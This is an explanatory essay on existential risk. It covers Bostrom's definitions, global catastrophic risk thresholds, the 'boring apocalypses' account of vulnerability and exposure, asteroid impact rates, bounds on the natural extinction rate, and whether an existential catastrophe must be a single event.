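# Existentially adverse outcomes and existential hazards: how accumulated harms could permanently foreclose humanity's recovery

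## What existential risk means and how it came to be studied through hazards

An existential risk is the possibility that humanity will die out, or will survive with its long-term prospects permanently and drastically reduced. The field that studies these risks is small and a little over two decades old, with roots in philosophy and in scientists' warnings about nuclear weapons. Researchers study asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and ask how governments might prevent or prepare for them. Most of this work starts from a hazard, meaning a source of harm, and follows its effects forward. One can also start from the catastrophic outcome and work back through every route that leads to it. The two approaches may identify different dangers, and the difference affects what a government should try to prevent.

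### Bostrom's definition

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Later writers mostly adapt this definition or argue with it. Bostrom reached it by describing risks in terms of scope (how many people are affected), intensity (how badly each is affected) and probability. Leaving probability aside, he divided scope into personal, local and global, and intensity into endurable and terminal, which makes a grid of six categories.

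| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's term "terminal" covers more than death. For a single person, he counts a life sentence or a permanent severe brain injury as terminal, because either one irreversibly cripples the victim's chance of living the life they hoped for. He does not count a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years as terminal, because humanity could eventually recover from them, horrible as they would be. Whether a harm is terminal therefore depends on its permanence, which the death toll alone cannot establish.

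Bostrom revised the scheme in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The new wording requires that the extinction be premature and that the lost potential be for desirable development. The first condition excludes a case he had noticed in 2002, in which a civilisation ends because the universe runs out of usable energy, but only after realising much of its potential. He also expanded the grid. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, reproduce a simplified version in which scope extends over generations as well as the globe, severity runs from imperceptible through endurable and crushing to hellish, and existential risks are at the far end of both scales.

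The 2013 paper also sorts the bad outcomes into four classes based on technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching maturity, as a sufficiently large asteroid could cause. In *permanent stagnation*, people survive but never reach maturity. For instance, a nuclear war might destroy industrial civilisation, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild because their ancestors had already burned the easily reached coal and oil. In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches maturity in a form that wastes nearly all of its promise, such as a worldwide tyranny stable enough to last for good. In *subsequent ruination*, things go well at first but humanity later loses its prospects, perhaps because competition slowly selects for descendants who no longer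 care about anything we would value.

These classes replaced an earlier set called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In Bostrom's 2002 definitions, only bangs had to be sudden, and he described whimpers as gradual. He thought crunches, the class that permanent stagnation later replaced, were much less probable than bangs, and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

Not everyone accepts such a broad definition. Whether a future counts as flawed depends on what one thinks desirable, a difficulty Bostrom acknowledged. The definition Congress enacted in 2022, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, avoids this problem by covering only the potential for human extinction. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood et al., 2023), a briefing note for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), also includes the irreversible collapse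 of society worldwide. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is as broad as Bostrom's. A permanent but prosperous global tyranny would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions but not under the U.S. statute.

### Four meanings of "risk"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists several technical senses of the word "risk", four of which matter here. A risk can be an unwanted event, as when a doctor describes lung cancer as one of the risks smokers face. It can be the cause of the event, such as smoking. It can be the probability of the event, as in the statement that a smoker's risk of dying early from a smoking-related disease is about 50%. Or it can be that probability multiplied by a measure of severity, such as the number of deaths. This last sense is fairly new and entered risk analysis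 with an American study of reactor safety in 1975.

All four senses of risk apply to the fate of humanity. Extinction is an existential risk in the first sense, and an asteroid is one in the second. The probability of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, which Ord estimates at roughly 1 in 6, is a risk in the third. In the fourth sense, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive is a risk of 800,000 expected deaths, not counting the people who would never be born. Bostrom notes that counting future generations multiplies the harm by a further factor, whose size depends on whether and how steeply one discounts future benefits.

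Confusing these senses of existential risk can make people seem to disagree more than they do. Ord estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a volcanic eruption this century would cause an existential catastrophe, permanently ruining humanity's prospects. A 2022 article by Cassidy and Mani put the chance of an eruption big enough to threaten civilisation as high as 1 in 6. Sundaram and Mani treat the gap as a sign that Ord wildly underestimated the danger, but they are comparing the probability of an outcome with that of a possible cause. Both figures could be right if about one such eruption in 1,700 led to permanent ruin. The real disagreement is over that ratio, which depends heavily on the condition of the societies the ash falls on.

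Whether something counts as a risk also depends on whether its probability is judged by what people know or by the actual facts. Before the first atomic test, some of the scientists involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because, given what was known at the time, the chance was not zero. In everyday usage, risk depends on the actual facts. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous is uncertain, but is at no risk of being poisoned because the snake has no poison. Bostrom's usage seems better for making decisions, since people can only base them on what they know at the time. It does mean that research alone can eliminate an existential risk, by showing that the feared outcome was impossible.

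Separate names make it easier to distinguish the senses of "existential risk". An *existentially adverse outcome* is extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, however it comes about. An *existential hazard* is a single source of harm sufficient by itself to cause that outcome. *Existential risk* is the possibility or probability of the outcome.

### Global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of enormous worldwide loss of life or well-being, whether or not humanity could recover. The usual threshold is the death of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today. This threshold comes from a 2016 report by the Global Challenges Foundation and the Global Priorities Project. The report's definition, as quoted by ScienceAlert, also includes events or processes that "have a comparable impact".

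Nobody claims that a tenth of the world's population is a natural threshold, and the choice of threshold greatly affects which events count as global catastrophes. Sundaram and Mani attribute an earlier threshold, ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss, to Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed 6 to 20 million people, so on all but the lowest estimates the pandemic was a global catastrophe by the earlier threshold, though the newer threshold is at least 40 times its death toll.

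A few older disasters come closer. In an article on the 2016 report, HuffPost reported that the 1918 influenza killed up to one person in twenty worldwide, and that the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearer to one in six. Sundaram and Mani put the Black Death's toll above half of the world's population, but that looks like a figure for the worst-hit parts of Europe. If the lower estimates are right, humanity has passed the one-tenth threshold at least twice and recovered both times. Partly for this reason, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed in 2022 to raise the threshold to a quarter of the population and to require severe disruption of critical systems such as food, so that the term would cover only events without historical precedent.

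Writers also differ over whether existential risks are a kind of global catastrophic risk. Stauffer and colleagues treat them as a separate category, reserving "global catastrophic" for disasters from which recovery is possible. Sundaram and Mani describe existential risks as the extreme subset of global catastrophic ones, though their working definition also requires that recovery be possible. The subset view is more useful because nobody may know, when a catastrophe strikes, whether humanity will recover. But it needs the clause about comparable impact, because a threshold based only on deaths would miss a slide into permanent stagnation that never killed a tenth of humanity at once.

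### A field built on a list

Most early writers on existential risk studied one hazard at a time. Sundaram and Mani, following a history of the field by Simon Beard and Phil Torres, trace its beginnings to physicists such as Leo Szilard and Robert Oppenheimer, who were alarmed at the uses of their own work. Early writers typically started with a single event and worked out its consequences. For example, they argued that nuclear war would start fires, the fires would lift soot into the stratosphere, and the soot would block sunlight, causing people to starve.

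Bostrom brought philosophical definitions to the subject but kept much of this format. His section on bangs is a ranked list, with separate headings for nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered viruses, natural pandemics and asteroids. The asteroid entry shows why the format is attractive, because it gives a threshold, a frequency and a countermeasure that specialists can check and improve. To wipe out humanity, an asteroid would probably have to be more than 1 kilometre across, and more likely 3 to 10. A body of at least 1 kilometre strikes about once every 500,000 years, and with enough warning, a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting it. Few other entries on the list are nearly as well defined.

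A list also suggests a way of adding up the danger. In what Bostrom calls the direct method, one identifies the separate ways of failing, gives each a probability, and subtracts the total from one:

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The sum is correct only if the ways of failing do not overlap and the list is complete. Bostrom guarded against omissions by adding an entry for "something unforeseen". He also left out several foreseen dangers, including supervolcanoes, loss of biodiversity, the build-up of air pollution and a gradual loss of human fertility, because he judged them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. Most lists now include supervolcanoes, and the one in the U.S. Code names them alongside severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden changes to the climate and emerging technologies. Bostrom may well have been right that none of the slow environmental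 losses could end humanity by itself, but assessing each danger separately does not show what several might do together, or what one might do to a world already weakened by something else.

The list has also shaped institutions. Research centres organise many of their programmes by hazard, with one group for AI and another for biological threats, and Sundaram and Mani find that governance is usually organised the same way. Even Stauffer and colleagues, who want more attention paid to how disasters escalate, began with an inventory of 302 hazards. They surveyed experts on which of these might become a global catastrophe and ended up with ten. They then added climate change and AI as processes that could create or worsen other hazards. The inventory seemed to have no entries for the AI-related hazards that existential risk researchers often discuss.

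### Hazards and disasters

Researchers who study ordinary disasters use the word "hazard" narrowly, for only one of the factors that produce a disaster. UNDRR's *Definition* describes a disaster as a serious disruption of a community or society that results when hazardous events interact with exposure, vulnerability and capacity. Exposure refers to the people, houses and infrastructure in the area the hazard reaches. Vulnerability refers to the physical, social or economic conditions that make those people and things more likely to suffer harm.

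Two earthquakes in early 2010 show how much exposure and vulnerability matter, as well as the hazard itself. On 12 January a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti, with its epicentre about 25 kilometres from the capital, Port-au-Prince. On 27 February a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile, releasing around 500 times as much energy. Yet it killed 525 people, according to PreventionWeb's *Stop writing about Natural Disasters*, compared with some 160,000 to 200,000 in Haiti. Many of the buildings in Haiti were informal constructions, some on slopes, with poor foundations or too little steel. Chile had earthquake building codes and a history of enforcing them. Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* attributes the contrast to very different levels of exposure and, above all, vulnerability.

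Exposure can make almost as large a difference. In July 2025 an earthquake about as strong as the Chilean one occurred off Kamchatka, a thinly populated peninsula in the Russian Far East. It indirectly caused one death. The deadliest of these three earthquakes had the lowest magnitude.

This reasoning hardly applies to a big enough asteroid, because everyone on Earth is exposed and no building code would help. Such an asteroid is an existential hazard because its size means that vulnerability would make very little difference to the outcome. Vulnerability matters more for most of the other threats on the usual lists. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave many survivors, whose fate would depend on food supplies, institutions and whatever else had already gone wrong. Smaller harms, which nobody would list as threats to humanity, also fall on societies that may be sturdy or fragile. A moderate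 hazard did more damage in Haiti than a far larger one did in Chile. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argued that something similar could hold for humanity as a whole. Could humanity reach an existential outcome without any single hazard large enough to cause it?

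## Why an existential hazard is sufficient but not necessary

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas presented *Governing Boring Apocalypses* at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk in 2016 and published it in the journal *Futures* in April 2018. SJ Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted it in a 2024 anthology, where they describe its approach as widely adopted. Liu and colleagues accept Bostrom's account of which outcomes humanity should avoid, but they argue that the field had neglected slower and more complex routes to those outcomes because it looked mostly for single events that would end humanity quickly and directly.

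### Two routes to one end

An existential hazard is a cause, while an existentially adverse outcome is an end state, so it makes no sense to ask which is worse. Humanity would be equally extinct whether an asteroid killed everyone within a year or wars, crop failures and failing institutions did so over two centuries.

Writers on the subject often blur this distinction. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) reports that Bostrom and Ćirković call an existential risk an adverse outcome but treat risk in general as probability multiplied by consequences. Liu and colleagues themselves define an existential hazard as an existential risk that has materialised, which makes the risk a cause.

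With cause and outcome kept apart, the first half of their thesis, that an existential hazard is sufficient, is true by definition. To show that it is not necessary, one needs only a single possible route without one, and such routes are easy to imagine. A pandemic might kill everyone except a few thousand people on remote islands, and a volcanic winter might then starve the survivors, although neither would have ended humanity alone. As a statement about what is possible, the thesis is hardly controversial. Its importance depends on how probable such routes are:

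P(O) = P(E) + P(not E) × P(O | not E)

E means that at least one existential hazard occurs during some period, and O means that the outcome comes about. The first term is P(E), because E guarantees O. Suppose P(E) is 5% and the chance of the outcome without an existential hazard is 1%. The total is then about 6%, and eliminating every existential hazard would reduce it to 1%. If the two figures were swapped, the total would still be about 6%, but eliminating every existential hazard would reduce it only to 5%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the indirect routes may be more probable, but they do not estimate either figure.

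### The argument from past collapses

Liu and colleagues take the indirect routes seriously partly because civilisations have collapsed before, often without any spectacular blow. They cite the geographer Jared Diamond, for whom collapse can be a slow process that emerges from complex interactions, and this is why they call such apocalypses "boring". They also cite the historian Niall Ferguson, who describes civilisations as systems that seem stable for a long time and then fall apart abruptly after a slight disturbance. The two accounts are compatible if the weakness builds up slowly and the collapse itself is fast. Ferguson compares such a civilisation to a sandcastle that collapses when one more grain lands on it. That grain is no larger than the thousands before it, so studying it would do little to help anyone save the castle.

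The next premise is that societies which once fell separately now form a single system, so a failure that would once have ended one civilisation could now end all of them. This is plausible as a claim about how far a collapse would spread, but it does not show that collapse has become more likely. Baum (2018), in *Resilience to global catastrophe*, points out that no historical civilisation had today's global networks, advanced technology or population of over seven billion, and argues that these features increase resilience in some ways and decrease it in others. For example, trade lets a country buy grain from another continent when its harvest fails, but a country that has stopped growing its own grain will go hungry if the ships stop coming.

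Liu and colleagues are cautious about the last step, from collapse to an existentially adverse outcome. They write that the collapse of civilisation might trigger such an outcome, or possibly amount to one. The historical cases are decent evidence that small shocks can topple weakened societies, but much poorer evidence that humanity as a whole could fail to recover, because humanity survived every collapse in the record and people went on to build new states and cities.

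### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

To explain how a modest shock could do so much damage, Liu and colleagues borrow a formula from disaster research:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In their words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". The contact between the two is what they call exposure. They then attach the word "existential" to each factor in turn:

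- Existential risk = existential hazard × vulnerability × exposure
- Existential risk = hazard × existential vulnerability × exposure
- Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × existential exposure

An existential hazard is an event so large that human weaknesses hardly affect the result. One example Liu and colleagues give is a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes this region of space uninhabitable. But an ordinary shock is enough if society is already very fragile (an existential vulnerability) or if the shock reaches a great deal at once (an existential exposure), for instance through infrastructure the whole world depends on. A society could have both problems, and Liu and colleagues allow for this by joining vulnerability and exposure with "and/or".

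They also concede that some trigger is always necessary, because vulnerability alone cannot make even a badly weakened system fail. The trigger might be an event that nobody notices, and they think it would quite probably consist of many minor occurrences. This trigger is still a hazard, but an ordinary one is enough, and their thesis is only that an existential hazard is unnecessary. Treating risk as a product of hazard and vulnerability fits this concession rather well, because if the hazard is zero, the risk is zero however fragile the society.

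In other respects the formula does not work as mathematics. Liu and colleagues explain in a note that it only expresses how the variables relate and is not a valid equation. The reasons are still worth explaining, because readers who see three factors multiplied together may be tempted to fill in numbers.

One problem is that Liu and colleagues do not say what units their factors are measured in. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has a 1% chance of a severe flood each year, and such a flood would kill 2% of the inhabitants. Multiplying the three numbers gives two expected deaths a year, because the hazard is a yearly probability, the exposure is a number of people and the vulnerability is a fraction. Even if Liu and colleagues defined their factors this way, the product would be an expected loss, and a loss is existential only if humanity never recovers from it.

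When factors have no units, people usually score them instead, and multiplying scores can give arbitrary results. Suppose experts grade two threats from 1 to 5 on each factor. A threat graded 3, 3 and 3 has a product of 27 and ranks above one graded 5, 5 and 1, which has a product of 25. On a scale from 2 to 6, the same judgements would give 64 and 72, reversing the ranking. Nobody has a calibrated scale for the vulnerability of a civilisation, so there is no fact about which ranking is right.

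The formula also leaves out time. A famine before a war gets the same score as one after it, and ten shocks in a year count the same as ten in a millennium, even though people would have had time to rebuild between shocks spread over a millennium. Because the formula multiplies its factors, halving vulnerability always halves the risk it gives. In practice, halving vulnerability would achieve nothing against a large enough asteroid, but might remove nearly all of the danger for a society close to a tipping point. The formula also leaves out the effect of one factor on another, as when a bad harvest uses up the grain reserves that would have softened the next one.

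A conditional probability avoids some of these problems:

Risk = Σ P(h) × P(O | h, v, e)

The sum runs over all hazards h, and the last term is the probability of an existentially adverse outcome given that hazard and the current levels of vulnerability v and exposure e. For an existential hazard, this term is close to one at any level of vulnerability a human society could realistically achieve. For most other hazards, it is close to zero until vulnerability becomes severe. This version still leaves out how v and e change after every shock, which later models of cumulative risk try to represent.

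### Sorting weaknesses by responsibility

Most of *Governing Boring Apocalypses* is a classification of vulnerabilities and exposures. Three of its four main types follow legal categories of fault.

| Type of vulnerability | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | The basic conditions of human existence | People need an almost uninterrupted supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | A failure to act (omission) | Nobody has built a warning system for supervolcanoes |
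| Active | Action without proper care (negligence) | Farmers across the world grow the same few uniform staple crops |
| Intentional | A deliberate choice (intention) | A nuclear power keeps missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack |

The passive and active types each divide into built, institutional and cultural vulnerabilities. A security flaw in a computer chip used worldwide is a built vulnerability. Institutional vulnerabilities come from the top down, as when governments fail to coordinate on known dangers, and cultural ones come from the bottom up, as when distrust of the authorities undermines disaster relief.

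Liu and colleagues sort exposures into the same four types, and also ask whether society or nature is directly at risk. Their example of an exposure that people knowingly accept is New Orleans. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding the city, although it knew the site would remain unsafe even with better defences. People had reasons of culture, history and livelihood for going back. Liu and colleagues use the case to show that societies often decide on grounds other than survival, not to criticise those who returned. They suspect the same is true at every level of government.

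The classification comes from law, so it is good for identifying who could have acted differently. It does not indicate how likely a weakness is to matter, and its categories overlap. Nuclear weapons, for example, are a hazard on the usual lists, an intentional exposure in one of the paper's tables, and an intentional vulnerability in the other because of how armies deploy them.

Liu and colleagues also classify asteroids in two ways. They count the lack of an asteroid defence as a passive vulnerability, because the technology exists and nobody has deployed it. But they count exposure to asteroids as ontological, a type they reserve for dangers beyond humanity's present technical means. They admit that this boundary can move, and it has moved since they wrote. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into an asteroid's moon about 150 metres wide. According to *Placing the Near-Earth Object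 Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025), the collision changed the moon's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and its orbital period by 33 minutes.

### How large an asteroid has to be

Asteroids are the best test case for the idea of an existential hazard, because their effects range from nothing to the end of complex life and astronomers can estimate how often each size hits Earth. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) estimates impact rates for bodies up to 5 kilometres across, using some 15,000 detections from a telescope survey and infrared measurements of how much light asteroids reflect. *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts* (Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi, 2021) covers the larger bodies that cause mass extinctions, using a simulation of nearly 130,000 asteroids over a billion years. The figures for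 a 100-kilometre body in the last row come from *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (Salotti, 2022), which draws on the Moon's cratering history.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Approximate chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Over 140 m | 19,000 to 24,000 years | 1 in 200 |
| Over 1 km | 570,000 to 660,000 years | 1 in 6,000 |
| Over 5 km | about 33 million years | 1 in 330,000 |
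| Over 10 km | 250 to 500 million years | 1 in 2.5 to 5 million |
| About 100 km | 3 to 30 billion years | 1 in 30 to 300 million |

These numbers are less certain than they look, particularly for the largest bodies. Astronomers know of only two near-Earth asteroids about 10 kilometres or more across, Eros and Ganymed. *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* (2017) estimated one impact by a body over 10 kilometres across every 1.2 billion years, while earlier studies had implied about seven every billion years. Estimates for smaller bodies agree better. Nugent and colleagues simulated five million objects for 150 years, and three of them hit the Earth. Scaled to the roughly 22,800 real objects over 140 metres, this gives one impact in about 11,000 years, or about twice the rate in the table. One more or one fewer hit would have changed the estimated rate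 by a third.

A 100-kilometre asteroid comes as close as any to a pure existential hazard. Salotti concludes that it could make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, although the exact mechanism is uncertain. For a more extreme case, *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* gives the mass of a body that could boil the oceans if all its energy went into heating them. Grain reserves, good government and sturdy buildings would make no difference to the outcome of either impact. The chance of such an impact in any given century is tiny.

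It is less clear whether a body about 10 kilometres across would be enough, even though one of roughly that size probably killed the dinosaurs. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord treats a similar impact as a threat of human extinction. Salotti thinks some people would survive, and *Extinction of the human species* does not settle the disagreement. The outcome may depend on where the asteroid lands. Kaiho and Oshima (2017), in *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, found that the dinosaurs' asteroid did so much damage because it hit rocks rich in hydrocarbons and sulphur, which filled the stratosphere with soot and sulphate. Rocks with enough hydrocarbons cover only about 13% of the Earth's surface. An identical asteroid that landed elsewhere would probably not have caused a mass extinction.

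Whether a hazard is "sufficient by itself" also depends on human preparation and the technology of the time, except for the very largest hazards. Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* describes a calculation by the physicists Philip Lubin and Alexander Cohen, who think humanity could break up an asteroid of this size with nuclear explosives, given six months' warning. If they are right, an asteroid that might have ended humanity in 1700 might do no harm today.

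The asteroid Bennu is much smaller, about 500 metres across, and has a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting Earth in September 2182. *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* (Dai and Timmermann, 2025) used a detailed climate model to simulate the effects of dust from an impact on land. In its worst case, with 400 million tonnes of dust, the average global temperature fell by 4°C and precipitation by 15%. Plant growth fell by up to 36% on land and 25% in the sea. Within two years, over 90% of the dust had settled and temperatures were back to within about 1°C of normal. With a quarter as much dust, the cooling was 1.6°C.

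Nothing in these results suggests that such an impact could end humanity by itself. The death toll would depend largely on food. If harvests fell as much as plant growth did, which is a rough assumption, a year at 36% below normal would leave the world short of about four months' supply. The world could get through that year without mass starvation only if it had reserves of that size and a way of sharing them, or if people found other food. In *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes*, Baum and Denkenberger (2015) note that in a global shortage, unlike a local one, there is nobody outside to send aid. They compare stockpiles, which are versatile but expensive, with agriculture adapted to the new conditions and with foods made from sources such as wood or natural gas. The last option costs little beforehand, but people would have to scale up production after the disaster.

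Trade would matter because the damage would be uneven. In the simulation, the impact was in January and the worst cooling was in Eurasia and North America. Plant growth increased slightly in parts of South America, north-east Africa, north-west India and south-west Australia. If ships kept sailing and governments allowed exports, some regions could help to feed others. If exporters closed their ports, people in importing countries could starve while there was still grain for sale elsewhere. The season would also matter, because after a June impact much of the dust would spend the first six months over the southern hemisphere.

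Nugent and colleagues think a mission like DART could prevent an impact by deflecting an asteroid of about 150 metres, given years to decades of notice. A 500-metre asteroid of the same density has about 37 times the mass, so the same push would change its speed by less than a tenth of a millimetre per second. Deflecting it would require more notice or a much heavier spacecraft. Astronomers have found only about 40% of the asteroids between 140 metres and 1 kilometre, according to *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026), and those that approach from the direction of the Sun often go unseen until shortly before they arrive.

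Once astronomers have found an object, they can track it well. In early 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further observations soon removed the concern. An impact on the Moon remained possible until February 2026, when observations with the James Webb Space Telescope ruled it out, two years before ground-based telescopes would have observed the asteroid again (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). Even a late warning could save lives, since people can leave the area. An asteroid about 200 metres across might kill nobody if it fell in a remote part of the ocean, but could affect a million people in a crowded region.

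A small asteroid could also trigger a much larger disaster. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, surveyed the research on asteroid risk and found that it concentrates on physical and environmental effects. It omits some human consequences, including the possibility that an asteroid explosion could accidentally start a nuclear war. This is plausible, since Baum notes that there have been many false alarms of nuclear attack and that an asteroid has exploded near the US air base at Thule in Greenland. The asteroid would then be an ordinary hazard, and the missiles ready to launch on warning would be the vulnerability that made it catastrophic.

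Researchers know much more about how often asteroids hit than about what would happen to people afterwards. In a NASA presentation, Mathias (2019) described the standard model of global effects, from regional weather disruption to human extinction, as based entirely on assumptions rather than specific physics. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) discusses an estimate that asteroids kill an average of 91 people a year, about half of them in impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. The estimate sets the threshold for such a catastrophe well below the best guess of 3 kilometres, which in effect assumes that the climate is very sensitive to dust or that people die easily when the climate changes. What looks like a measure of the hazard therefore already includes assumptions about vulnerability.

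### What 200,000 years of survival show

Asteroids are only one natural danger, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, found a way to limit the total without listing them. If natural causes have the same chance of ending humanity every year, at a rate μ, the probability of lasting at least t years is

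P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long; at 1 in 87,000, it would have a one-in-ten chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000. These calculations show only how badly a high rate fits the record. Estimating the probability that the rate is low also requires a prior view of which rates are plausible.

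An obvious objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived long enough to invent fossil dating can do this calculation, so anyone who does it will find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world has been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection with several models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. When that depends on a single chance event, the bias is small. Even if the event is extremely rare, their most cautious bound rises only from 6.9 to 8.3 in 100,000 per year, because in a very dangerous world the few species that became capable of science would be those that did so unusually early, and their records would be short.

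The bias becomes serious only if science takes a nearly fixed time of around 200,000 years to develop, with almost no chance of developing sooner. This seems unlikely, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Data on other species, which are not subject to the same bias, also fit the bound. Fossil estimates of the mammal extinction rate go up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years.

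Humanity's survival over 200,000 years is good evidence that natural existential hazards are rare. Baum (2022) nevertheless disputes the conclusion that natural hazards hardly matter, arguing in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the risk of global catastrophe from natural sources may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found. The survival record is about extinction, and it cannot show how a modern civilisation would cope with a shock that foragers lived through. For most of that time there were no cities, power grids or grain markets. An eruption large enough to ruin global agriculture today might have made hunter-gatherers go hungry for a few seasons and left no trace in the survival record.

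Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so it excludes nuclear weapons and man-made climate change. It only weakly limits estimates of natural dangers that modern life has made worse. A natural disease, for example, might once have died out in one valley and can now travel by plane. Anyone who claims that such diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year would have to believe that modern conditions have made them at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times on the strictest bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most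 cautious bound.

The same formula rules out much less for newer dangers because their record is so short. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and with a food system as globally connected as today's for no longer than that. Under the one-in-ten standard that gave a bound of 1 in 87,000 for natural causes, 81 years of survival rule out only annual extinction risks above about 1 in 35.

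## Whether an existential catastrophe must be a single event

A long decline into ruin might include no moment that anyone would call a catastrophe, yet the field's main definitions usually describe an existential catastrophe as an event. This is partly a matter of wording, but it affects research, because researchers who look for events of a certain size will leave out any path to ruin made up of smaller ones.

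### Ord's decisive moment

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe refers to humanity's long-term potential, by which he means the whole range of futures still open to it. He says he has in mind "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that are bad in total. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, treats this remark as typical of how people think about AI.

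For Ord, a true existential catastrophe is the moment at which humanity fails for good. One of his reasons is that people normally use "catastrophe" for one event. He admits that many smaller failures could have an equally bad result. If people went on mistreating one another for the rest of history, or never got round to doing anything worthwhile, the future would be terrible, but no catastrophe would have caused it. His other reason is that humanity might recover from a disaster that looked decisive at the time. The next few generations would find it horrific, but over thousands of years it might look like one dark age among several.

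Neither reason is very strong. Ordinary usage is looser than Ord suggests. People call the Irish famine a catastrophe, although it took several years of failed harvests. The point about recovery shows only that an existential catastrophe must be irreversible, whether it results from one event or many. A language, for example, can die out for good because one family after another stops teaching it to its children.

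Ord's example also conflates leaving potential unused with losing it. People who never do anything great may still be able to, whereas people who exhaust their soil and forget how to run their power stations have lost some of their potential. The second case meets every part of his definition except the requirement of a single event. Ord also holds that lost potential cannot be regained, because no new futures open up to replace those that have closed. If so, small losses are never offset, and enough of them could use up nearly all of humanity's potential.

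Elsewhere in the book Ord is more flexible. In a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Michael Aird collected several such passages and argued that an existential catastrophe can be slow or may not look catastrophic. Ord's main worry about climate change, for instance, is that people alive now could make a much later disaster almost certain, in which case the existential catastrophe would be happening now. He also counts an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress as an existential catastrophe, and compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers immediately, but the child's prospects may never recover. The harm in these last two examples is slow but follows from one choice, so they do not show that a catastrophe can consist of many events.

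### Bostrom's whimpers

Bostrom's 2002 classification already included gradual loss. In what he calls a whimper, a posthuman civilisation (one whose members have gone far beyond present human abilities) evolves "gradually but irrevocably" until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a tiny degree. He thought two kinds of whimper had a significant probability. In one, competition erodes humanity's values. For example, the winners of a race to colonise space might be those who use all their resources to launch more probes, leaving nothing for any other purpose. In the other, hostile aliens conquer humanity over a long time, because people have by then spread across a vast region.

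The colonisation race is a good counterexample to Ord because no single launch matters much. But Bostrom also thinks that choices in the near future may set civilisation on course for this outcome, and that the race could be impossible to stop once it began, so the only feasible way to avoid it may be never to start. This kind of whimper would then have a decisive moment, long before anyone noticed the damage.

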